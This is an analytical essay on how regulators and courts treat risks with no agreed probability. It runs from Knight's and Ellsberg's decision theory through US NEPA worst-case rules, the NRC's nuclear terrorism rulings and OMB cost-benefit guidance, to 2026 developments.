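# Unquantifiable risk as a formal category in the regulation of catastrophic technologies

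## What it means to call a risk unquantifiable

In December 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, declined to study a terrorist attack in its environmental review of a proposed store for spent reactor fuel. One reason was that the likelihood of an attack on any particular site "is not quantifiable". The NRC then applied the same reasoning to a store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006).

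An unquantifiable risk is a possible harm whose probability nobody can state with authority. Regulators and scientific advisers face such risks when a technology is new or when the accident they fear has never happened. Many have a formal category for them, defined in a law, guideline or official procedure, that attaches consequences to any risk placed in it. The wording varies ("unquantifiable", "deeply uncertain", "cannot be ruled out"), and the consequences vary much more. Some labels trigger restrictions, and others call for further study. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's label removed the risk of attack from the environmental review, while the agency continued to prepare for attacks under its separate security rules.

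### Knight's distinction

Most of this vocabulary comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who was trying to explain profit. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he argued that if businesses knew the exact odds of every loss, they could treat losses as ordinary costs, and competition would eliminate profit. Champagne makers, for example, can't predict which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share bursts every year, so they can treat the breakage as a cost like labour. Fire losses become similarly predictable once an insurer covers enough buildings.

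Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds of a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the odds of a fire, but can count past fires. A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory can do neither. The manufacturer can make an estimate, but there are no sufficiently similar decisions from which to count how often such estimates are wrong. Knight proposed using "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. By that definition, "unquantifiable risk" is a contradiction in terms, but lawyers and regulators use "risk" more loosely and still use the phrase.

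Whether a risk is quantifiable therefore depends on whether anyone can group the case at hand with enough others like it. Catastrophes tend to have too few similar cases. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber notes that the worst events are often unprecedented, such as runaway AI, or extremely rare, such as global pandemics from new viruses. Farber calls the resulting condition deep uncertainty, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but have no agreed or reliable probabilities for them.

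Knight conceded that the difference between risk and uncertainty is a matter of degree. No event is wholly unique, so anyone willing to accept a loose enough comparison can always group it with others and count the outcomes. It would be possible to tabulate how many factory extensions succeed, for example, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer staking the business on the result. An agency that calls a risk unquantifiable is therefore partly deciding how loose a comparison it will accept. Knight also conceded that people regularly put odds on one-off events and even judge how good those odds are. He thought these judgements indispensable in business but did not consider them measurements.

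### Ellsberg's two urns

Knight also wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances of drawing either color were equal. Forty years later, the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg proposed a pair of bets in which many people decline to do that.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms*, imagined two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black. The second also holds only red and black balls, in a mix that nobody discloses. A player can win $100 in either of two bets:

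- The player wins if the ball is red, and chooses which urn to draw from.
- The player wins if the ball is black, and again chooses the urn.

Many people choose the known urn both times, a pattern that laboratory experiments have repeatedly confirmed. Let *p* be the probability that such a player assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. Choosing the known urn for red makes sense if *p* is less than 0.5. Choosing it for black makes sense if 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, which means that *p* is greater than 0.5. No single probability, even a mistaken one, can meet both conditions.

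Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, pointed out that anyone can remove the disadvantage of the unknown urn by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back, which makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the mix. Farber accepts that avoiding the unknown urn may be irrational in a laboratory, where the subjects know for certain what could be in it, but thinks it much more reasonable elsewhere. If two models of a situation give completely different answers, that is a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may lie outside both, as it would if the urn contained green balls or the prize never arrived.

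Farber's defence seems right for regulators. Raiffa's coin also doesn't help them because the trick relies on the player being able to take either side of the bet for the same prize. An agency deciding whether to license a reactor can't bet on "meltdown" and "no meltdown" on equal terms.

### Kinds of not knowing

In both of Ellsberg's urns, the player at least knows that the ball will be red or black. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, dropped that assumption. Stirling's *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* presents a grid with one axis for knowledge of likelihoods and another for knowledge of outcomes. The examples here include some from Stirling's later work.

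| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk: airline accidents | Ambiguity: genetically modified crops |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: an attack on a nuclear store | Ignorance: ozone-destroying chemicals, before anyone knew what they did |

Risk is the condition in which ordinary risk assessment works. In *Nature* in 2010, Stirling wrote that such assessment can be appropriate for airline and road safety statistics, consumer products in normal use and the epidemiology of familiar diseases, but warned that surprises happen in these areas too.

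The grid uses "uncertainty" in Knight's sense, which was later called deep uncertainty. The nuclear store is an example. Engineers can describe how attackers might strike it, what weapons they might use, and how much radioactive material might escape, but they have no frequency of attacks to multiply the release by.

Stirling uses "ambiguity" to mean a dispute over what the outcomes are, or which of them count as harm. Economists use the same word for Ellsberg's unknown urn, where the probabilities are missing. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling 2012) gives the example of genetically modified crops. One party worries about human health, another about rural livelihoods or indigenous food cultures, and another about who controls the patents. Better probabilities would not settle this dispute, and it could continue after every consequence had already happened.

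Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. The halogenated hydrocarbons that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and benign. An assessor could have evaluated every recognised hazard of these chemicals correctly and still have missed the important one, because nobody had considered the mechanism. Frontier AI is a current candidate for this category. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with drug safety, where regulators know what liver damage looks like but not how often a new drug causes it. For the most advanced AI systems, the paper argues, nobody can list all the possible harmful events, which puts the problem beyond even Knight's uncertainty.

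In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) says that the four conditions usually occur together, and warns that the grid is a heuristic and shouldn't be read as a taxonomy. Stirling's own examples show the overlap. Ozone depletion appears under ignorance in 2016, but in 2012 it illustrated the danger of treating uncertainty as risk. The difference between uncertainty and ignorance still matters in practice. An agency can write scenarios for an attack it can describe, but for a mechanism nobody has thought of, about the best it can do is watch for early signs and keep its decisions reversible. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from past failures, is to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

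The grid has no box for indeterminacy, an idea that goes back to the British sociologist Brian Wynne's *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992). An outcome is indeterminate when it is still open because it depends on what people and institutions go on to do, so there is no fixed probability for better instruments to find. Wynne's *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (2019) adds that experts forget the conditions under which their knowledge held and extrapolate far beyond them. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic fluids in old electrical equipment, are an example. A calculation for sealed equipment is of little use in predicting what happens when somebody breaks the equipment up for scrap, which is the stage where Stirling says containment failed. The groups opposing the Diablo Canyon store made a similar argument before the Ninth Circuit when they said that building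 the store would itself make an attack on the plant more likely. If so, the probability of an attack depends in part on the decision it is supposed to inform.

### The Bayesian objection

Some people deny that any risk is unquantifiable. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person's betting behaviour reveals. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain accident happens this year. Someone who thinks $3 is the fair price, and would buy below it and sell above it, gives the accident a probability of about 3 percent. This works even if the accident doesn't belong to any class of similar events. A standard argument that these prices ought to obey the rules of probability is that a person whose prices break them will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Stirling quotes a blunt statement of the conclusion, that "it is always possible to obtain a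 probability".

The Bayesian can add that an agency that licenses the plant without stating a probability of disaster still acts as though that probability were low enough. And if it calls the danger both unquantifiable and "remote and speculative", as the NRC did, it is making a claim about probability that nobody can check.

Stirling's answer gives up more ground than one might expect. It allows that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, and that the exercise may be useful. What it denies is that the exercise yields one value with a claim on everybody. (Stirling also enlists the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probabilities "do not exist". That is an odd ally. De Finetti was a founder of the Bayesian school, and meant that probabilities exist only as degrees of belief, which is the objector's own position.)

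A degree of belief is hard for an official to defend when experts disagree. Unlike a gambler, the official has to tell an applicant, the neighbours and perhaps a judge why the figure is one in a thousand when another expert says one in a million, and "that is how confident I feel" won't persuade whoever loses. Regulators do sometimes accept such figures. In a 1983 policy statement that the Ninth Circuit later quoted against it, the NRC said that safety analyses could use experts' subjective probability estimates, or qualitative assessments, where data on possible causes of an accident were thin.

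Estimates of the same risk can differ enormously, even in fields that look mature. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who had read only one of those studies would have thought its figure more conclusive than it was.

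The Bayesian seems to be right about a person deciding alone. But the official has several probability estimates and no agreed way to choose among them, which is why deep uncertainty is defined as a lack of "agreed or reliable" probabilities and not as the impossibility of assigning any.

### Deciding with and without the number

The ordinary way to compare options uses expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose that licensing some activity brings a benefit of 10 units if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while refusing the licence brings 0. With a probability *p* of catastrophe, the expected value of licensing is

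10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 10 − 1,010*p*

which is positive as long as *p* is below roughly 1 percent. If every serious expert puts *p* somewhere between one in a million and one in ten thousand, their disagreement is wide and makes no difference, because the licence comes out ahead throughout. If the estimates run from one in a million to one in twenty, expected value recommends opposite things depending on whom the agency believes. A missing probability does its damage when the plausible values fall on both sides of the line.

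The maximin rule needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so a regulator applying it here would refuse the licence, even if *p* were one in a billion. Farber calls it a blunt tool, especially where precaution is expensive or means giving up large benefits. Softer rules give some weight to the best case as well as the worst.

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective measures. The version accepted by the most states, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations text on environment and development, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for cost-effective measures. The principle doesn't select an option as maximin does, though people often equate the two. Stirling points out that it concerns the reasons for intervening and leaves the form of action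 open, so a label, a monitoring scheme or a ban may satisfy it.

Calling a risk unquantifiable leaves open how much evidence of danger is enough to require precautions. *The Idea of Precaution*, an essay on the ethics of regulating biotechnology, examines the thesis that a duty to prevent damage exists even when people know only that its probability is greater than zero. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so a regulator who applied only this test would owe precautions against almost any disaster that anyone could describe. A workable category therefore needs a further condition.

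### Four questions about any such category

Two agencies can both call a risk unquantifiable and treat it in opposite ways, depending on how they answer four questions.

1. What puts a risk in the category? The trigger may be a lack of data, a disagreement among experts, or a formal finding that the evidence does not exclude a danger. Someone also has to decide how plausible the danger must be before it counts.

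2. What is the default, meaning what happens to the activity while the evidence is still missing? It may go ahead, stop, or continue under conditions. Since the evidence may stay missing for decades, the default can turn out to be the whole decision.

3. Who bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply the missing evidence? It may lie on the regulator or on the developer. Stirling objects to treating this as a single thing, and separates how strong the evidence must be, what level of proof is enough, who has to do the persuading and who pays for the analysis. A developer might pay for every study while the regulator still has to show that the danger is real.

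4. How does a risk leave the category? More research is the usual answer, and for an engineering failure that nobody has yet tested it may be a good one. Wynne is suspicious of it as a general answer. When officials admit to scientific uncertainty, Wynne argues, they typically take it to mean that control will come soon, once scientists have done more research of the same kind. Where the outcome depends on what people will do, or on a mechanism that nobody has thought to look for, that research can go on indefinitely without producing the number.

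## US environmental reviews: worst cases and terrorist attacks on nuclear plants

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major action, such as licensing a nuclear plant, before they take it. The Act governs only the procedure, so an agency may accept a harm once it has properly described it.

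In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), issued a binding rule to keep agencies from writing that nobody knew an effect and moving on. The rule, whose text appears in the Federal Register (1986), required an agency to disclose that information was missing. If the information was essential to the decision and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to write a worst-case analysis and indicate how likely the worst case was.

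A danger fell into this formal category when evidence about it was missing. The agency bore the burden of proof, but the consequence was mild, since the project could proceed once the agency had published what might go wrong. CEQ's 1981 guidance gave the example of a plant whose cooling system sucks in young fish. If nobody knew how many fish would be lost this way, the agency had to consider the loss of the whole fishery, along with likelier and less drastic outcomes.

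### A supertanker in Galveston Bay

The first appeals court to interpret the rule did so in a dispute over a proposed oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas. The terminal would serve supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons, more than six times the average size of the tankers already using the bay. About 98 percent of Texas's commercial fishing relied on fish that spend part of their lives there. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issued the permits, modelled how an average spill would spread over 24 hours and concluded from this that any spill would do only minor damage to the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to study a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

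In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit ordered a worst-case study of a large oil spill, although everyone agreed that no existing method could track such a spill beyond the first 24 hours. The lower court had left the spill out because any analysis would be guesswork. The Fifth Circuit held that the worst-case rule applied precisely when the information was beyond the state of the art, so requiring an accurate method would abolish the rule. Analysts could still use what they knew about tides and currents to project where the oil might go. Their projections needed a factual basis but didn't have to be as rigorous as the rest of the environmental impact statement.

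The Corps also argued that the accident was too remote to study. The court answered that remoteness affected how much weight the analysis deserved but did not excuse the Corps from writing it. The Corps had to describe the disaster, say how improbable it was, and consider both when deciding whether to issue the permits. It could still issue them, but it could not "hide behind its ignorance" of the worst case.

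*Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (Houck 2010) exaggerates in saying that such an accident happened in Galveston Bay a few years later. The newspaper report it cites concerned 500,000 gallons of oil, while a full supertanker of the size proposed in *Sigler* would carry roughly 90 million.

### The case against worst cases

Agencies and developers complained mainly that a worst case has no natural limit. Someone who has imagined a tanker losing its cargo can add a hurricane, and then a fire at the refinery. CEQ summarized the complaints by saying that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted that summary in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told CEQ in 1985 that the rule had no visible connection to the disciplines that deal with uncertainty, and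 that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". CEQ added that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful.

This is a strong objection to the 1978 wording. The rule set no minimum level of plausibility, so it faced the difficulty that *The Idea of Precaution* raises about duties that begin at any probability above zero. But the Fifth Circuit had already begun to set a limit by requiring a factual base. In 1985, Houck, a law professor at Tulane University, had urged CEQ to let the courts decide case by case what was too speculative. Houck's example was a canal for tankers of toxic chemicals that rarely leak but would contaminate a huge area if they did. A rule that screened out improbable events would exempt such a project from the analysis it needed.

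The worst-case requirement also may not have been a heavy burden at first. A 1980 CEQ review found that environmental statements rarely mentioned it. Pressure to repeal the requirement seems to have grown after judges began to enforce it.

CEQ first proposed a minimum probability, in 1983, and then withdrew the idea after critics warned that it would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. In April 1986 it replaced the rule altogether. It still endorsed the aims of the 1978 version, according to its notice in the Federal Register, but thought that worst-case analysis could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency that could not get the information had to do four things:

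- state that the information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
- summarise the credible scientific evidence that did exist;
- evaluate the possible effects, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The rule still covered low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis had the support of credible scientific evidence, was not pure conjecture, and satisfied the "rule of reason", the courts' name for common sense in applying NEPA. CEQ declined to define credible evidence narrowly, and it required agencies to report responsible opposing views. But it no longer required them to weigh the need for a project against its uncertain dangers in the environmental impact statement, and left that balancing for the final decision.

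The new test depended on how well a danger was understood, whatever its probability. A supertanker spill would probably have passed, since tankers are known to sink and oil to drift, although the Corps might have objected that no accepted method went beyond 24 hours. A harm with an undiscovered mechanism would have failed. For example, before anyone had linked halogenated chemicals to ozone loss, an agency would have had no evidence to summarise. The 1986 rule therefore covered deep uncertainty reasonably well but offered almost no protection against ignorance.

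### What CEQ gave, CEQ could take away

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, continued to require worst-case analyses after CEQ dropped the requirement. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman 1989) describes two cases in which the court ordered agencies to write them. One concerned a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to permit at Sandy Butte in Washington State, where the effect on a herd of mule deer was uncertain. The court reasoned that the 1978 rule had only written down what judges already required under NEPA, so repealing the rule did not end the duty.

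The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Earlier judges had required agencies to describe environmental effects even under substantial uncertainty, but had never required them to do so through a worst-case analysis. CEQ had created that requirement itself and had given good reasons for withdrawing it. The justices also made clear that NEPA restricts agencies very little. Once the Forest Service had followed the procedure, it could have approved the resort even if the entire deer herd would be lost.

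Houck blames the loss of the worst-case rule for the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 people and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. The Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed to oil companies, had used the average of past spills to forecast that 400 to 21,000 barrels would spill over 40 years and that a total loss of control over a well would last half a day. From 2004, it exempted most drilling in that part of the Gulf from further environmental review.

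The explanation is only partly convincing. The 1986 rule still covered catastrophes supported by credible evidence, and the agency had plenty of it, having counted 39 blowouts between 1992 and 2006. Separate offshore drilling regulations still required companies to provide a worst-case scenario, and regulators approved plans that barely contained one. An agency that overlooked those requirements might well have overlooked another. Houck is more persuasive about enforcement. Citizens' groups could sue over a missing "worst case analysis" because it was easy to see whether a statement contained one. After 1989 few such lawsuits succeeded.

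### Leaving terrorism out at Diablo Canyon

The NRC used this history when it refused to study a terrorist attack on the proposed fuel store at Diablo Canyon. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had applied in December 2001 to keep spent fuel beside the reactors in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a resident named Peg Pinard asked for a hearing on the environmental effects of an attack. The NRC turned them down in 2003, and later that year it issued a 26-page assessment that found the store would have no significant environmental impact. The NRC gave four reasons for excluding terrorism, and the Ninth Circuit found all four unreasonable in 2006.

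The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the licence, relying on a 1983 Supreme Court case about restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island. Nearby residents in that case wanted the agency to consider their psychological distress, and the justices required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and its effects. The Ninth Circuit thought this was the wrong test, because the 1983 case concerned the step from a physical change (a greater risk of accident) to its effect on people's minds. The dispute at Diablo Canyon was over an earlier step, from the licence to the attack itself. For that step the Ninth Circuit asked only whether the attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the agency need not discuss it. In 1988 it had used this test to excuse the Air Force from considering whether a new emergency communications network might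 help bring on a nuclear war.

The NRC had declared attacks remote as a matter of law, without answering the groups' claim that the store would attract them. The court could not reconcile the agency's claim that the threat was speculative with the effort and money the government had spent on countering it. Since 1977 the NRC had required plants to defend against a "design basis threat", which specifies how many attackers to expect, how well trained they would be, and what weapons they would have. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency began a "top to bottom" review of security, ordered more guards and patrols, and set up a new office for nuclear security.

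That argument is stronger against "remote" than against "unquantifiable". People often guard against dangers whose odds they can't state, so heavy spending doesn't prove that the NRC had estimated the probability, though it does suggest that the NRC thought it too high to ignore.

**Nobody can determine the risk, so the analysis would be meaningless.** The court replied that an agency can study the methods and consequences of an attack without knowing its probability. The NRC was already doing this kind of work in its security programme. Nothing in NEPA, the judges held, allowed an agency to remove a consequence from the analysis by labelling its risk unquantifiable. (The precedent they cited for this was a dissenting opinion in a Third Circuit case of 1989, which was a hint of trouble to come.)

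The court also doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, citing the government's national terrorism alerts and a commercial index of terrorist threats. This was the weakest part of the ruling, because a national alert level doesn't give the chance of an attack on a particular plant, which was what the NRC had said it could not calculate. The court's main conclusion did not depend on this point.

**The NRC argued that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis.** This was true after the Supreme Court's ruling on the ski resort, but the Ninth Circuit called it a non sequitur because the groups had asked for the range of likely effects of a successful attack, not for the most extreme attack imaginable. The NRC had confused an improbable event with a worst case. An unlikely event can have moderate effects, and the worst possible outcome can be likely, as when a project will probably destroy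 the nesting sites of eagles.

The NRC argued that NEPA's hearings and published documents were unsuitable for discussing how to attack a nuclear site. The court accepted that the agency could withhold sensitive findings, but noted that in a similar case in 1981 the Supreme Court had held that the Navy must carry out an environmental review even if it could not publish the results. The need for secrecy also didn't explain why the NRC would not listen to what the groups wanted to tell it.

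The judges sent the case back without saying what the NRC should conclude or exactly how it should carry out the study. They also rejected the groups' separate claim that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to a hearing on security at the whole plant.

### One label, two coasts

In 2007, while considering a licence renewal for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the NRC announced that it disagreed with the Ninth Circuit and would study terrorism under NEPA only at sites in the western states under that court's jurisdiction. New Jersey sued, arguing that the agency should have examined an aircraft attack on the plant.

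The Third Circuit ruled for the NRC in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), applying the causal test from the Three Mile Island case, which the Ninth Circuit had rejected. It reasoned that the attackers' crime and the failure of the government bodies responsible for preventing it would come between the renewed licence and any damage, and that the NRC had no control over the airspace. It also accepted the NRC's earlier finding that sabotage would do no more damage than the severe accidents the agency had already studied. The court noted that its case differed from the Ninth Circuit's because renewing an existing plant's licence is less likely to cause an attack than building something new, but it also openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit's choice of test. After the ruling, whether a nuclear plant's environmental review had to consider an attack depended on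 the plant's location.

The Third Circuit held that the licence was not legally the cause of harm from an attack, so even a precise probability of attack would have made no difference. This is a more durable way of excluding the danger than the NRC's original label, "unquantifiable", which better evidence about the likelihood of an attack could undermine.

In California, the plaintiffs' victory was limited. The NRC staff studied an attack on the Diablo Canyon store in 2007 and again found no significant impact. They called the probability very low, though still impossible to quantify, and estimated that even a severe plausible attack would give the nearest resident a radiation dose below 5 rem, the yearly limit for a US nuclear worker. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the secret scenarios behind this estimate. The NRC refused, and in 2011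 the Ninth Circuit upheld both the refusal and the study, so the group could not check the most important parts of the analysis it had forced the agency to do.

### The common rule disappears

The substance of the 1986 rule on missing information survived these disputes and lasted until 2025. CEQ's power to bind other agencies came from an order President Carter signed in 1977, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. CEQ concluded that without the order it probably lacked the authority to issue binding rules. In February it published an interim rule removing all its NEPA regulations, and the rule took effect in April. CEQ received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made the removal final without changes on January 8, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

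The sentence that kept unlikely disasters in environmental reviews was removed along with the regulations around it, for reasons unrelated to the merits of analysing catastrophes. Each agency now relies on its own procedures and on the Act itself, which Congress amended in 2023 to cover "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects. The 1986 rule used the same phrase but added that a catastrophe could be reasonably foreseeable even if its probability was low. Congress did not include that definition in the Act, so an agency that wants to leave out a remote catastrophe has more room to argue that it was not foreseeable. Farber has proposed reusing the rule's wording in cost-benefit analysis.

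Courts have also become less willing to question such choices. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the agency approving a proposed railway to carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere, because those were separate projects outside the agency's authority. It also told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decisions about how deeply to investigate, as long as those decisions fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

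### A disaster with a number attached

A nuclear case of July 2026 involved a danger that the NRC did quantify. The agency uses a generic environmental statement when it extends the licences of nuclear plants, by up to 20 years at a time. In 2024 it revised this statement and classed the environmental impact of severe accidents, those that badly damage a reactor's core, as "small". Such an accident could do enormous harm, but the NRC multiplied the consequences by their probability, which it put extremely low. Individual plants can normally rely on this classification instead of repeating the analysis.

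In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected two environmental groups' objection that the NRC had not properly accounted for ageing reactor parts or for the storms and floods that climate change might bring. The NRC had started from a deliberately pessimistic 1996 risk estimate, which it had already considered small. Its newer estimates were on average about 120 times lower. (The agency called this a decrease of more than 10,000 percent, but a risk cannot decrease by more than 100 percent.) Other factors increased the risk, but only by a factor of four or five.

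The court asked whether ageing or climate change could plausibly use up this margin. Nobody had estimated, or even speculated, that worsening storms could reduce it much. The NRC also assumed that its maintenance rules would keep the failure rate of parts roughly constant. In 2012 the same court had refused to let the NRC rely on its monitoring programme instead of analysing leaks from spent-fuel pools. This time the court accepted the programme as support for an analysis the NRC had carried out.

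As in the earlier licensing example, refining an estimate is of little use if it would have to rise a hundredfold to change the conclusion. A large margin allows for errors in the quantities the analysts included, but it is less reassuring about accidents they never thought of, because their calculation of the margin left those accidents out.

The people challenging the agency also had to show very different things in the two nuclear cases. At Diablo Canyon, Mothers for Peace could win without giving a probability of attack, because the NRC had none and had done no environmental analysis of an attack. The groups in *Beyond Nuclear* faced a long quantitative study and needed evidence of an error large enough to overturn it. They can still ask the NRC to waive the generic finding for a plant with special circumstances. Applicants must also report significant new information, and the agency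 has promised to revisit the statement every 10 years.

### What the NRC proposes to do with remote effects

Two weeks before that ruling, on July 7, 2026, the NRC proposed to rewrite its NEPA regulations. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explain the proposal to a law firm's clients in the nuclear industry in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul*. The proposal would redefine the "effects" that a review has to cover, leaving out those that are remote in time or place, that result from a lengthy causal chain, or that the NRC has no power to prevent. A review would no longer have to cover a harm just because it would not have happened without the licence.

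"Remote" in this definition refers to distance and causation, so the proposal does not exclude a danger merely because its probability is low or unknown. A core meltdown caused by a failed pump would apparently still count, since the effects still covered are mainly those on radiological safety and on national defence and security. A terrorist attack is harder to classify. It involves security, which the NRC regulates, but the agency could describe it as the end of a long causal chain or as something beyond its power to prevent. The Third Circuit accepted similar reasoning in 2009. The Ninth Circuit based its opposite view on the Act, which the NRC cannot amend, so a new regulation would not automatically settle the disagreement.

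The proposal would also create new "categorical exclusions" for licence renewals, construction permits and other common approvals. These exclusions exempt whole classes of decisions from detailed environmental review. This change could matter more in practice because, where an exclusion applied, the NRC would not normally prepare a detailed statement that could discuss a catastrophe, with or without an estimate of its probability.

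The rule was still a proposal when Kriha and colleagues described it on July 16, 2026. The NRC was accepting comments until August 21, and a final rule would take effect 30 days after publication. Kriha and colleagues expected opponents to challenge the rule in court if the agency adopted it as proposed.

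## US cost-benefit guidance when probabilities are missing

A major regulation meant to prevent a catastrophe has to pass a harder test than an environmental review, which only has to describe the possible catastrophe. Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, the agency must assess the rule's costs and benefits and, unless the law requires otherwise, may issue it only if the benefits justify the costs. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to do this in Circular A-4, and its regulatory office reviews the results. An agency can usually estimate what a rule will cost, but to estimate the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, it needs to know how much less likely the rule would make the event, which may be unknown.

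The Circular dates from September 2003 and has one short passage on missing probabilities. If scientific uncertainty is so large that analysts can't say how likely each scenario is, they may present a range of plausible scenarios without probabilities, with any information that helps judge which is most likely. OMB's example is an environmental effect on which a few studies strongly disagree. If the uncertainty significantly affects the conclusion about net benefits, the agency "should consider additional research prior to rulemaking".

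Farber complains that OMB left out how to build the scenarios and what to do with them. An agency could describe one future in which nothing happens and another in which millions die, and still have no method for choosing between a rule and no rule. If the agency follows the advice about research, the activity continues by default without the new rule while the agency studies the danger, and the Circular gives no criterion for when it has studied the danger enough. OMB thought more information especially valuable before irreversible or large upfront investments. This is a good reason to hesitate over an expensive rule, but the catastrophe that the rule is meant to prevent would also be irreversible.

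### A revision that lasted about a year

OMB proposed a new version in April 2023 and completed it that November. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, describe the draft as a 91-page document that expands the guidance on uncertainty. Two of the changes mattered for catastrophes. In 2003, OMB had told agencies to generally assume that society is risk neutral, so that a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. The revision gave agencies more room to treat the gamble as worse than the certain loss. It also replaced the standard 3 and 7 percent discount rates, which convert future losses into present ones, with a 2 percent rate that declines in the distant future. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now is worth about $1.2 billion today at 7 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent and $138 billion at 2 percent.

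Both changes would have raised the estimated benefit of preventing distant disasters, but the agency would still have needed a probability to calculate that benefit. They also had little time to take effect. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. OMB rescinded it on February 12, 2025, and reinstated the 2003 text, which agencies were again citing in 2026.

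### How an unknown benefit becomes zero

The executive order defines costs and benefits to include those that are hard to quantify but essential to consider. In practice, a benefit without a dollar figure is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the total.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had acted arbitrarily by putting no dollar value on reductions in carbon dioxide. NHTSA had set its 2006 fuel economy standards for light trucks by looking for the point at which stricter standards would cost more than they were worth. It put a value on the fuel saved and on several other effects, but left out carbon dioxide because it thought the published estimates varied too widely. The court held that although the estimates covered a range, the value was "certainly not zero", and that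 NHTSA had put figures on other uncertain benefits, such as energy security. It also rejected NHTSA's argument that assigning no value was different from assigning a value of zero.

The judges were right that leaving a benefit out of the calculation had the same effect as valuing it at zero, because NHTSA was choosing how strict to make the standards by adding up dollars. But the ruling helps less with a catastrophe that nobody has managed to put a dollar value on. NHTSA could choose from published estimates, while an agency worried about an unprecedented accident may have none.

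In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar choice about air pollution. In a rule on gas turbines, it said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which can cause heart and lung disease and early death. EPA said that earlier analyses had often given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard EELP, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). It said it would still count the tons of pollution avoided and would consider other ways of valuing them.

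Stirling's comparison of energy studies showed that false precision is a real problem. The usual remedy is a wider range, and EPA used one elsewhere in the same analysis. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains that nobody knew how many operators would build a new, more efficient type of turbine, for which the rule relaxed the limits. EPA assumed two to four every five years and concluded that the rule would save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million overall, at a 3 percent discount rate. It counted 30 years of fuel savings for each of these turbines but counted their emissions only through 2032.

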